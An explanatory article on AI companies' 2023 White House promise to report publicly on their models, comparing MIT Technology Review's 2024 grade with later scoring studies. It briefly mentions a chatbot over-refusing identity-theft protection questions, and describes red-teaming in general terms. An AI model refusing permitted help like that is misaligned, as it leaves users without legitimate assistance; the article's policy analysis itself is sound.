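# MIT Technology Review's 2024 verdict on AI companies' promise to the White House to report publicly on their models

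## What the companies promised to publish

The White House commitments are eight voluntary promises about artificial intelligence that seven US companies made to President Biden's administration on July 21, 2023. The companies were the technology giants Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and three younger firms that mainly built AI models, Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI. In commitment 6, all seven agreed to report publicly on what their AI systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses they are and are not suited to. A year later, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the companies what they had done about their promises, and graded this one "More work is needed". The companies had agreed to publish less than the short version of the promise suggests, and whether the grade is fair depends partly on that narrower scope.

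### Who signed, and what

The list of signatories grew twice. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on September 12, 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Robert Seamans of New York University had noted that Apple and Elon Musk's xAI were missing from the July 2023 group. Apple became the sixteenth signatory on July 26, 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), but xAI is not on the list.

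The full text fills three pages, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In it the companies promise to:

1. test their models for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that let anyone who obtains them run it;
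4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for people to tell whether sound or images come from an AI system;
6. report publicly on capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, including societal risks;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

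These commitments are voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), found no terms on enforcement or compliance, but it noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could enforce them indirectly. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has in the past treated a company's failure to keep a public promise as one. OpenAI published the full July text on its own website as *Moving AI governance forward*, so it at least has made the promise under its own name. But much of the wording is too vague for a deception case, which requires a promise definite enough to break.

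The White House also gave no one the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. In *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, an Associated Press report published on the day of the announcement, O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted that some commitments involve outside oversight but don't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Three days later, in commentary published by the think tank CNAS (2023), Tim Fist wanted companies to have some way of proving that they had met particular commitments. He worried that a company could do something on paper without doing it well enough to reduce the risk. The White House set up no such mechanism, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) call a key design flaw in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a study that scored all sixteen signatories.

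The White House described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in September called them a "bridge to government action". The companies said they intend the promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force. That clause names no country and doesn't define "substantially", which matters more now that some laws require model reports. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien wondered in 2023 how much force the promises would have without legislation. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments, as Wang and colleagues note, so they outlived the order at least on paper.

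### Model cards and red-teaming

When the companies signed, the field already had a type of document for this purpose, the model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its test results under various conditions, such as for people of different races, ages or sexes. They wrote two examples, one for a model that detects smiling faces and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Someone considering the smile detector can use its card to see whether it makes more mistakes on some faces than on others.

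*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the proposal's nine sections: basic details of the model, its intended use, factors that may affect its performance, metrics, training data, evaluation data, numerical results, ethical questions, and caveats and recommendations. Commitment 6 overlaps with much of this, most plainly intended use and caveats. It also covers dangerous capabilities and the results of deliberate attacks on the model, neither of which has its own section in the proposal.

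Some companies call their documents system cards or service cards. Strictly, a model card describes only the model, while a system card describes the whole product, including any filters and tools the developer has added. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that in practice each kind of card often includes material that belongs in the other. The label makes no difference under commitment 6, since its heading covers the capabilities of a "model or system".

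Red-teaming is testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), describes it as simulating attacks or misuse to learn how to prevent them. A tester might pose as a criminal who wants help writing malicious software, try different phrasings, and record which ones get past the safeguards. The commitments also call this adversarial testing. Commitment 1 lists areas that deserve particular attention: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the model's use of tools and control of physical equipment, its ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.

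### Two wordings of one promise

The White House worded commitment 6 in two ways. The shorter version is in the July 21 fact sheet, which AGORA archived as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In it, the companies commit to report publicly on "their AI systems' capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use". The report is to cover "both security risks and societal risks", with effects on fairness and bias as the example. The fact sheet doesn't limit this commitment to particular systems, so someone who read only that version would reasonably conclude that the companies had promised a report on everything they offer.

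The fuller wording, in the three-page White House document, opens with a reason: users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the AI systems they use. The duty that follows is smaller than the reason for it. The companies commit to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", and each report should contain four things:

- the safety evaluations that the company carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities, so far as they are "responsible to publicly disclose";
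- any serious weaknesses in performance that bear on what the model is suitable for;
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of the adversarial testing by which the company judged whether the model was fit to deploy.

In the last sentence of Commitment 1, the companies also agree to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the same reports. A complete report should therefore cover how the company tested the model as well as what the tests found.

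Wang and colleagues point out that commitment 6 is the only one in which the companies promised to publish evidence of what they do. A company could guard its model weights perfectly, as commitment 3 requires, without disclosing how. Because commitment 6 requires a public report, an outsider can at least check whether the report exists.

Four days after the announcement, Kahn (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge*, that the companies were mostly already reporting in this way. If he was right, the promise can't have changed much that summer. But it gave outsiders a list of contents to check later reports against, and a company that has signed such a list has a harder time explaining why it stopped reporting.

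### What the text leaves open

The most obvious gap is timing, because the companies promised a report "for" each release but set no deadline. One can argue that the report should come out on the day of the release, since it is meant to inform users and a report published three months later doesn't help people who used the model in the meantime. But a company that published late could reply that it had never agreed to a deadline, and it would be correct based on the wording alone.

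The promise also leaves the level of detail open. Two of the four promised items are fairly concrete, since a report either gives the safety evaluations and adversarial test results or does not, but a "discussion" of societal risks could be forty pages or one paragraph. Model cards vary a great deal. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared recent documents from several developers and found that OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, with red-teaming by several outside organisations, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on which requests the model refuses, how well it withstands attack, and its potential for misuse. In a wider set of 100 model cards, technical categories of information were present more than 90% of the time and safety-critical ones often less than half the time.

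*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) is about models whose weights anyone can download. The safety sections of their model cards frequently consist of general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and don't describe how the developer tested for this, what failures it observed, or what kind of attack defeated the safeguards. A signatory that published only such a disclaimer would struggle to claim that it had reported its adversarial testing results, though it might just be able to claim that it had discussed societal risks.

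The companies may also leave out what is not "responsible" to disclose. This exception has a sound purpose, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone build one. But each company alone decides what the exception covers, and it need not say that it has left anything out. If a report contains nothing on biological risks, readers cannot tell whether the company withheld its test results or never ran the tests. A one-line statement that confidential results exist would settle this with little risk to security, but the commitment does not require one.

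The companies also choose which releases are "significant". The text doesn't define the word, so it is unclear whether an update to an existing model needs its own report. A model that a company uses only internally needs no report, because the promise covers public releases.

Finally, no auditor reviews the reports. The company runs the tests, or picks the outsiders who help run them, and then writes up the results. Commitment 1 brings in independent experts as testers but gives them no right to see or correct what the company publishes. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would get to test the version released to the public and not just an earlier one. A report could meet every requirement of commitment 6 without making clear whether its results had affected the release.

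Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would count as meeting it. They also suggest that companies publish what they have done for each commitment six months after signing. Commitment 6 specifies its goal fairly well compared with the other seven, but it barely specifies what evidence would count as meeting it.

### Which models the promise covers

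The words "within scope" in commitment 6 refer to the scope clause near the top of the document. In the July version, where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of models that a new one had to surpass were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The companies therefore owed no reports on models already on the market. Kahn objected at the time that the pledges did nothing about the harm those models could do.

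The White House changed the clause for the companies that signed in September. *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the text for that round, applies the promises about particular models only to those more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the ...". The White House probably made the change because few of the new signatories were about to overtake GPT-4, so those promises would have been empty under the July clause. The wording of commitment 6 stayed the same, but the drafters added some softer phrases elsewhere, for instance that companies would conduct red-teaming in a manner consistent with privacy laws and contractual obligations.

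Suppose everyone agreed on a single score for a model's overall power, and the strongest model on the market scored 100. A company whose best model scores 60 then releases one that scores 80. It owes a report under the September clause, because the new model beats the company's previous best, but not under the July clause, because the model is weaker than the strongest on the market. If the company later releases a cheaper model that scores 70, it owes no report under either clause, even if most people end up using that model.

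No such score exists, and the drafters didn't say how to measure "overall more powerful", so it is unclear how to rank a model that is better than its rivals at programming but worse at everything else. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level, and nearly every serious release will exceed it as models improve. If it means the day of the release, the threshold rises with the industry, and a company that is always slightly behind the leader never has to publish a report. Davis Wright Tremaine took the clause to cover the next generation of models, which fits either reading.

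It is also unclear whether the September clause replaced the July one for the first seven signatories. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope", but no sentence in the September document extends the change to the companies that had already signed. They scored each company on its flagship model but acknowledged that other models might also be in scope. Which clause applies could change a company's grade. Suppose one of the first seven released a model in early 2024 that beat its own previous best but not the best on the market, and published no report. It broke its promise under the September clause, but under the July clause it had promised nothing about that model if "current" means the day of the release.

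## How the magazine reached its verdict

For the first anniversary of the White House commitments, Heikkilä (2024) asked the first seven signatories what they had done to keep them. Six answered and Inflection declined. MIT Technology Review published the results on July 22, 2024, in *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* The verdict rests on answers from six of the eventual sixteen signatories, because Heikkilä did not ask the eight companies that joined in September 2023, and Apple signed four days after publication.

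Two outside experts reviewed the replies for the magazine. Merve Hickok lectures at the University of Michigan School of Information and works on AI, democracy and social justice. Rishi Bommasani is a Stanford researcher who later helped write the study by Wang and colleagues. Brandie Nonnecke, who directs the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, also commented. The magazine then gave each commitment a grade in words:

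| Commitment | Grade |
|---|---|
| 1. Test models with staff and outsiders | Good |
| 2. Share information about risks | More work is needed |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Good |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | More work is needed |
| 5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | Good |
| 6. Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and uses | More work is needed |
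| 7. Give priority to research on societal risks | Very good |
| 8. Develop AI that helps with large problems | Very good |

Commitments 2 and 4 got the same grade as public reporting. All three require a company to tell outsiders something or to pay attention to what outsiders tell it. The two commitments graded "Very good" are much easier to satisfy, because a company can point to almost any research on bias or any medical project.

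Each grade covers the companies as a group, so the grade for commitment 6 doesn't show whether Amazon reports better than Google. The magazine also gave no rules for awarding the grades. "Good" could mean that the companies had kept their promise or that they had done something worthwhile, and for commitment 6 those are quite different standards.

Most of the evidence was what the companies chose to mention about themselves. To grade commitment 6 against its text, someone would have to list every model each company had released since July 2023, remove those outside the scope clause, and check whether each remaining model had a report with the four promised contents. Heikkilä did not attempt this, and it would be a lot to expect from a news article on eight commitments.

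### The passage on public reporting

Heikkilä's main point about commitment 6 is that the promises leave "room for interpretation". She writes that companies can technically comply with this one while differing widely in how open they are. Her examples of what they offered begin with model cards, and she adds that Anthropic said it also tests its models for safety issues that may arise later. She also cites Microsoft's Responsible AI Transparency Report, Meta's Responsible Use Guide, and Meta's technical report on Llama 3, a family of models with downloadable weights.

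Of these examples, a model card on a new release is close to what the drafters described. Anthropic's statement is about testing, which belongs under commitment 1 unless the company also publishes the results. Whether the Microsoft and Meta documents count depends on what is in them.

### What Microsoft published

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (May 2024) is mostly about the company's procedures. It covers how Microsoft builds generative AI applications, decides whether and how to release them, and helps customers build their own, as well as how its responsible AI staff and research have grown. Product teams have to identify, measure and reduce an application's risks, and senior experts review the work before launch. The report also gives many corporate statistics, such as that 99% of employees had completed a training course with a module on responsible AI.

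Some of the case studies contain real test results. NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sources, tried to make Microsoft's image generator, Designer, illustrate false stories about politics and elections. Of the 275 resulting images, 12% contained problematic content. Microsoft improved its safeguards, entered the same prompts again, and found problems in 3.6%. In Commitment 6, the companies promised to report results of this kind. But Microsoft ran the second test itself, on prompts it already knew, so the lower figure is weak evidence about how Designer would handle new ones.

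The case study on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, is less informative. Microsoft writes that the team tested for risks such as insecure code, but doesn't report how often the tool suggested it. The figures it gives are about productivity and satisfaction, such as that 90% of the developers in one study reported writing better code with Copilot.

Microsoft did disclose one unflattering fact. In May 2024 it was still "building external red teaming capacity" so that outsiders could test highly capable models before release, about ten months after it had promised such testing under commitment 1. This disclosure is more useful to an outsider checking that commitment than most of the statistics are.

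Commitment 6 requires reports organised by model release. Microsoft did not organise the report that way, and it never claimed that the report fulfilled the commitment. In the foreword, its president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, write that the company decided in July 2023 to publish such a report every year, a step that "reached beyond" the White House commitments. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) introduced the second report.

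Microsoft's Transparency Notes are closer to what the companies promised. They describe the capabilities, limitations and intended uses of Microsoft's platform services for customers, and the company had published 33 since 2019. One covers Azure OpenAI Service, which customers use to build products on OpenAI's models. Commitment 6 doesn't specify whether the company that built the model or the one that sells access to it has to report on it.

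### Which Llama 3 report?

It is less clear which document Heikkilä means by Meta's technical report. MIT Technology Review updated the story with information from Meta, and Meta was publishing a lot about Llama 3 at the time.

Meta (2024) released the first two Llama 3 models on April 18, while it was still training larger ones, and promised a detailed research paper "once we are done training Llama 3". The paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), dates from July. According to the licence text on PaddleNLP's software documentation page *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Llama 3.1, the version that included Meta's largest model, was released on July 23, 2024. The magazine had published its article the day before. Heikkilä's "technical report" is therefore probably the July paper, which the magazine could have added in the update. She might also have meant the model card, available since April, and nothing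 in the article rules that out.

If she meant the paper, users of the April models waited about three months for it. In the meantime, they had the model card and the launch announcement. In the announcement, Meta described human and automated red-teaming, including tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks, but gave no results and referred readers to the card.

Meta may not have promised a report on its two April models. The July scope clause covers only models more powerful than any already released, and these two probably fell outside it. Meta called them the best of their size but did not claim that they beat GPT-4, and its human raters compared them with Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5. The September clause would cover the larger model if it was better than Meta's own previous best, as Meta believed. Heikkilä's passage leaves out the scope clause, so readers can't tell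 that Meta might have been publishing more than it had promised.

The April edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) advises developers who build products on the company's models. It covers choosing a use, adjusting the model, adding safeguards around it, and giving users a way to report problems. It warns, for example, that a chatbot instructed not to help with scams may also refuse to explain how to protect yourself from identity theft. This advice is sensible, but Meta refers readers to the model card for what Llama 3 can and cannot do.

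The July edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), written for Llama 3.1, has somewhat more about the model itself. Meta states that it has not tuned the model for safety in any language beyond the eight it supports. This limitation bears directly on appropriate use, so it belongs in a commitment 6 report. The guide again refers readers elsewhere, this time to the research paper, for details of how Meta tested the model's use of tools such as web search.

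### How much room the promise leaves

The magazine quoted the short wording of commitment 6, from the fact sheet in AGORA's archive. Heikkilä's point about interpretation is a fair reading of that version, which doesn't require test results or a separate report on each model. A company could therefore argue that an annual account of its procedures was enough.

The fuller White House text asks for reports on all significant new models within scope and lists four things each report should contain. Neither Microsoft's annual report nor Meta's guide would meet that requirement alone, so Heikkilä's reading is too generous to the companies about what kind of document counts.

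She is right about the level of detail. Suppose two companies attack their own models before release. The first publishes how many attempts it made, how many succeeded, which methods worked and what it changed afterwards. The second writes that experts tested the model in five areas and that the company judged the results acceptable. The second report is nearly useless to a reader, but the company could claim to have published the results of its adversarial testing, and the text sets no standard that would prove it wrong.

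In other respects the fuller text gives the companies more freedom than the wording the magazine quoted, which lacks the scope clause and the exception for results that would be irresponsible to publish.

### What Hickok asked for

Hickok wants the companies to be more open about their governance structures and about the financial ties between them. She would also like them to publish more on where their training data comes from, how they train their models, what safety incidents they have had and how much energy they use. Few of these requests have a counterpart in the promise:

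| Hickok's request | Nearest thing in the promise | Did the companies promise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governance structures | Safety procedures, which commitment 1 adds to the reports | Only where they concern testing and safety |
| Financial ties | Nothing | No |
| Data provenance | Discussion of fairness and bias | No, though a good discussion may need it |
| Training processes | Nothing | No |
| Safety incidents | Serious limitations in performance | Only if an incident reveals a limitation that affects suitable uses |
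| Energy use | Nothing | No |

Four of the six requests go entirely beyond commitment 6, and the other two mostly do. Commitment 2 of the White House text covers some safety incidents, but under it the companies share information with one another and with governments, and need not make it public. The three-page text never mentions energy use, and it mentions climate change only as a problem that AI might help to solve. Data provenance is a more ordinary request, since Mitchell and colleagues' original model card had a section on training data, but commitment 6 does not include training data in its list.

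Some companies had already published part of what Hickok wanted, though they hadn't promised to. Microsoft's report has several pages on governance, from the board committee that oversees its responsible AI policies to the employees who advise product teams. It covers financial ties in much less detail. Microsoft notes that its agreement with OpenAI lets both companies sell products based on OpenAI's technology, but it gives no sums.

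Meta was fairly open about training. In the April announcement, it listed the methods it had used to refine Llama 3 and disclosed that it had trained the models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). All of this text came from "publicly available sources", and more than 5% was in languages other than English. Meta did not name the sources, so outsiders can't check where the data came from.

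Hickok judged the companies by a broader standard than the wording of the promise. Hindi (2024), writing for the University of Michigan, quotes her as seeing "some good practices towards their own products" but nothing close to what she thinks necessary for good governance or the protection of rights. She also wants the United States to regulate. According to the university's headline, she called the companies "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI, which is stronger than what she said.

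A company could keep commitment 6 as written and still meet none of Hickok's six requests, so they are poor evidence that any company broke its word. The requests are still reasonable improvements, and what the public needs to know is a good standard, probably a more important one than the text of a voluntary promise.

### How harsh the verdict is

"More work is needed" is a mild grade, since it implies that the companies had already done some work. According to the article's much harsher subheading, the commitments had brought "no meaningful transparency or accountability".

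The two can be reconciled if the grade is about what the companies were doing in 2024 and the subheading is about what the commitments had achieved. If the companies would have published the same model cards anyway, their reporting could be decent even though the commitments had added nothing to it.

Bommasani told Heikkilä that it was not clear what the commitments had changed, or whether the companies would have taken the same steps without them. Microsoft's record gives his doubt some support, because the company set up its AI red team in 2018 and has published Transparency Notes since 2019. Kahn also observed in 2023 that the companies were mostly already reporting.

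However, the White House commitments probably did change something at Microsoft, if only the timing. The company cites them when it explains why it was arranging outside tests of highly capable models, and it promised its annual report in the same month that it signed. A proper test would need a comparison with similar companies that had not signed, but most of the leading US developers had signed.

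The White House was more positive. A spokesperson thanked the companies for their progress and repeated the president's call for Congress to pass legislation on AI. That call fits the administration's view in 2023 that the promises were only a first step. The administration had also announced the promises as an achievement, so it was unlikely to call them a failure a year later.

The subheading is easier to defend on accountability, because nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises. Nonnecke thought that without comprehensive federal legislation, the country should demand that the companies follow through. But she cautioned that they are "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated", a remark that CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies’ self-regulation* also quotes. This describes commitment 6 well and applies to some extent to the magazine's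 own exercise, because Hickok and Bommasani were independent of the companies they assessed but relied on the companies' own answers.

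## Whether other assessments agree

Wang and colleagues did much of the checking that Heikkilä had not attempted. They looked for what all sixteen signatories had published by December 31, 2024, rather than asking the companies what they had done. The companies averaged 64% on commitment 6, the second-highest average among the eight commitments. This score is compatible with the verdict "More work is needed" because the companies earned most of their points on the easier parts of the promise.

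### How the study scored the companies

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, yes-or-no questions that follow the wording of the White House text. Commitment 6 has seven, more than any other. Four match the contents the White House text required in each report. The other three, on capabilities, appropriate uses and inappropriate uses, come from the commitment's heading.

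A company got one point for an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The researchers read model cards, technical reports, blog posts and usage policies, and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, press coverage and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it had chosen to publish.

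Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", which is a little generous. Slightly more than half of the final answers are yes, and two people guessing in that proportion would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and full agreement. A one-point gap between two companies therefore means little. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements largely to the vague wording of the commitments.

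For most commitments, a company may score zero only because it did not disclose work it had done. Under commitment 6, the companies promised to publish, so a zero means that a company left out something the indicator required, unless the researchers overlooked a document.

### The results for public reporting

Among the first seven signatories, Anthropic scored 7 out of 7; Amazon and Google scored 6 each; Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 5 each; and Inflection scored 3. Together they earned 37 of 49 points, or about 76%. The nine companies that signed later earned 35 of 63, or about 56%, though IBM and Nvidia scored 6 each, more than OpenAI. Apple scored 1.

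The score table in the full version of the study by Wang and colleagues shows where the points came from:

| What the company had to report | All sixteen | First seven |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 | 7 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 | 7 |
| Limitations | 12 | 6 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 | 5 |
| Societal risks | 7 | 4 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 | 3 |

The companies earned 86% of the available points for describing their models' capabilities, limitations and intended uses, but 35% for the three indicators on risks and testing.

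The companies had good reasons to publish most of the descriptive material anyway. Publicizing a model's capabilities helps to sell it, and Wang and colleagues think market forces explain why every company reported them. A list of forbidden uses protects the company if a customer misuses the model. The researchers accepted such lists from Inflection's terms of service and Palantir's terms and conditions, though neither document is a report on a model.

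The result is worse if only the four items that the White House text required are counted. The sixteen companies then earned 29 of 64 points, or 45%, and only Anthropic supplied all four. The other fifteen did not necessarily break their promise, because the scope clause may have exempted some of them. Microsoft's score, for instance, is for Phi-4, a model it built itself, not for the OpenAI models it sells. Phi-4 was probably not more powerful than the best model on the market, so under the July clause Microsoft may not have had to report on it.

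### Where the scoring is too harsh or too kind

Amazon lost its one point on adversarial testing. In the technical report on its Nova models, it described human and automated red-teaming, inside and outside the company, but it did not publish the results, such as how often the attacks succeeded. Google and Meta lost the same point for much the same reason. These zeros are fair because the commitment explicitly calls for results.

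OpenAI's two zeros are more surprising, since it had the highest overall score across the eight commitments. It got no point for appropriate uses because its usage policies described only prohibited ones. It got none for limitations because the system card for its o1 model covered safety challenges but did not fully describe the model's limitations.

Denying OpenAI the point for limitations looks too harsh. The written criterion requires only that the limitations be specific to the company's own model, and the researchers were more lenient with other companies. Google got the point for a short section at the end of its Gemini report, and Cohere got it for stating which languages its model supports. By that standard, OpenAI should probably have scored 6.

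The researchers were also strict about safety evaluations, giving the point only for tests of severe risks, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or harm to children. Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published other safety results but did not get the point. Companies committed to report the evaluations they conducted, so it is debatable whether a company that never tested for weapons risks has failed to report. If those five companies had received the point, ten of the sixteen would have passed, and the average for commitment 6 would have risen from 64% to 69%.

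Other choices helped the companies. Because the researchers scored only flagship models, a company with an excellent report on its best-known model and nothing on the rest could still score 7. They also gave a full point for material in an older document. Anthropic's perfect score was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the information on that model's limitations and its intended and unintended uses came from the card for the earlier Claude 3 family, where a user would have needed to know to look.

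### Why a high score and a poor grade can both be right

Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published something on each point, while the magazine's reviewers asked whether the companies had published enough. A company may earn the full point for societal risks with one vague paragraph on fairness, and Hickok could still reasonably call its reporting inadequate.

Even the study's own findings are quite compatible with the grade "More work is needed". Nearly a year and a half after the promise, only three of the first seven signatories had published adversarial test results for their flagship models.

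The two assessments differ more sharply on model weights. The magazine graded their protection "Good", but in the study, weight protection has the lowest average score of all eight commitments. The published conference paper gives that average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference is entirely due to Palantir. The text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero, but the full version's tables give it all three points by default because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. The lower figure is more informative, since default points do not measure security. The discrepancy does not affect commitment 6.

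Even the first seven signatories earned only 8 of 21 points for protecting weights, or 38%, half their rate for public reporting. But Wang and colleagues gave credit only for public documents, while the companies could describe their security to Heikkilä without publishing the details. The low score therefore mostly reflects how little the companies published about protecting weights. Google, for example, got no point for protecting its weights from cyberattack because it had published nothing specific to its models, but it may still protect the weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full openness about security could weaken it.

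Wang and colleagues write that their findings "largely agree" with Heikkilä's. The two assessments agree on the general picture, that the companies had done a fair amount and outsiders could verify little of it, but they match less closely on individual grades. For the first seven signatories, the three commitments that the magazine marked "More work is needed" all scored between 71% and 76%, while the two it marked "Very good" scored 71% and 43%.

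These percentages are not a fair ranking either, because some indicators are much harder to meet than others. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which lowers the score for commitment 8. Companies whose models produce no sound or images got full marks for labelling such content.

Bommasani worked on both assessments, so their agreement counts for less than if they were independent. The conference paper says that "external researchers" commented for the magazine but doesn't say that one of them was an author. Its acknowledgments thank Heikkilä for discussions. However, the researchers published a reason for every score, so readers can check the scoring, which they couldn't do with the magazine's grades.

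### A second opinion from the first anniversary

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a news article also written a year after the promises, relies on different experts. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who had assessed AI companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch, thought most of the companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. This is close to Heikkilä's view of public reporting. Stein-Perlman also named outright failures, saying that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which commitment 1 specifically mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

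Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, said that even where companies claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, "we don't actually know the results" or exactly what they were testing for. He was speaking generally, and some companies had published results by the end of 2024. But the adversarial testing indicator later supported his claim for most signatories, including Amazon, Google and Meta.

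The article also gives a reason to be careful with the study's scores. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty, which rewards people who report flaws, excluded problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for commitment 4, partly because they found that it had expanded the bounty to cover such problems. Unless OpenAI changed the rules in the meantime, either Stein-Perlman or the study is mistaken.

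### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Neither assessment covers Hickok's broader requests, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers most of them. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT use it to score AI developers on 100 indicators, from the data behind a model to its effects on society. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies build other products on. Wang and colleagues based their scoring on the Index, and Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both projects, so the Index is not a fully independent check either.

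Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe all three editions. The one from December 2025 is the latest.

| Edition | Companies | Average out of 100 | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports submitted by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Seven companies' own reports; the researchers gathered the rest |

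The paper's abstract rounds the last average down to 40, while Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, has 41.

The researchers changed their method each time, so the averages are not directly comparable. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounted for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. The companies did disclose more, but they did so because the researchers asked, which is weak evidence that the White House commitments had made them more open.

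In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored 26, 32, 14 and 14. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so adding these four accounts for much of the apparent fall in the average from 58. Stanford University (2025) cautioned about the new criteria when it announced the decline.

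Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting reports, despite its perfect score for commitment 6. Among the early signatories, Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost 6 or fewer.

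The 2025 indicators at least partly cover five of Hickok's six requests, but not the one about financial ties between AI companies. A developer has to name its largest sources of each kind of data and disclose how it pays and protects the people who produce training material. It also has to report the electricity use, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run. Other indicators cover training methods, internal organisation, oversight before release, and reporting of security incidents and misuse.

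The companies did badly on much of this, and training data was among the topics on which they disclosed least. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, adds that they share "little to no information" about environmental or societal impact. Hickok's complaint was therefore still justified more than a year after she made it. IBM's score of 95 suggests that companies could meet most of her requests. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and companies of that kind scored well above the rest, so a company with millions of ordinary users may have less incentive to disclose as much.

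In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues also found that developers usually disclose tests of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. A company can publish such a score and earn the point for reporting capabilities, even though readers can't tell how well the score measures that ability.

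## What happens when a report is late, thin or missing

Wang and colleagues counted anything the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company lost no points by publishing late. Commitment 6 itself has no deadline and no penalty. OpenAI and Google each released an important model weeks or months before the report on it, and neither suffered any formal consequence. California has since made part of the promise a legal requirement, and OpenAI has already been accused of breaking the new law.

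### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and published its system card on August 8, 87 days later. When MIT Technology Review graded public reporting on July 22, people had been using the model for ten weeks without a full report. That delay would have supported the grade better than any example Heikkilä gave.

OpenAI had published a short summary at launch. It wrote that more than 70 outside experts had tested the model, and that the model had scored no higher than "medium" in any risk category of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It promised to publish a system card later.

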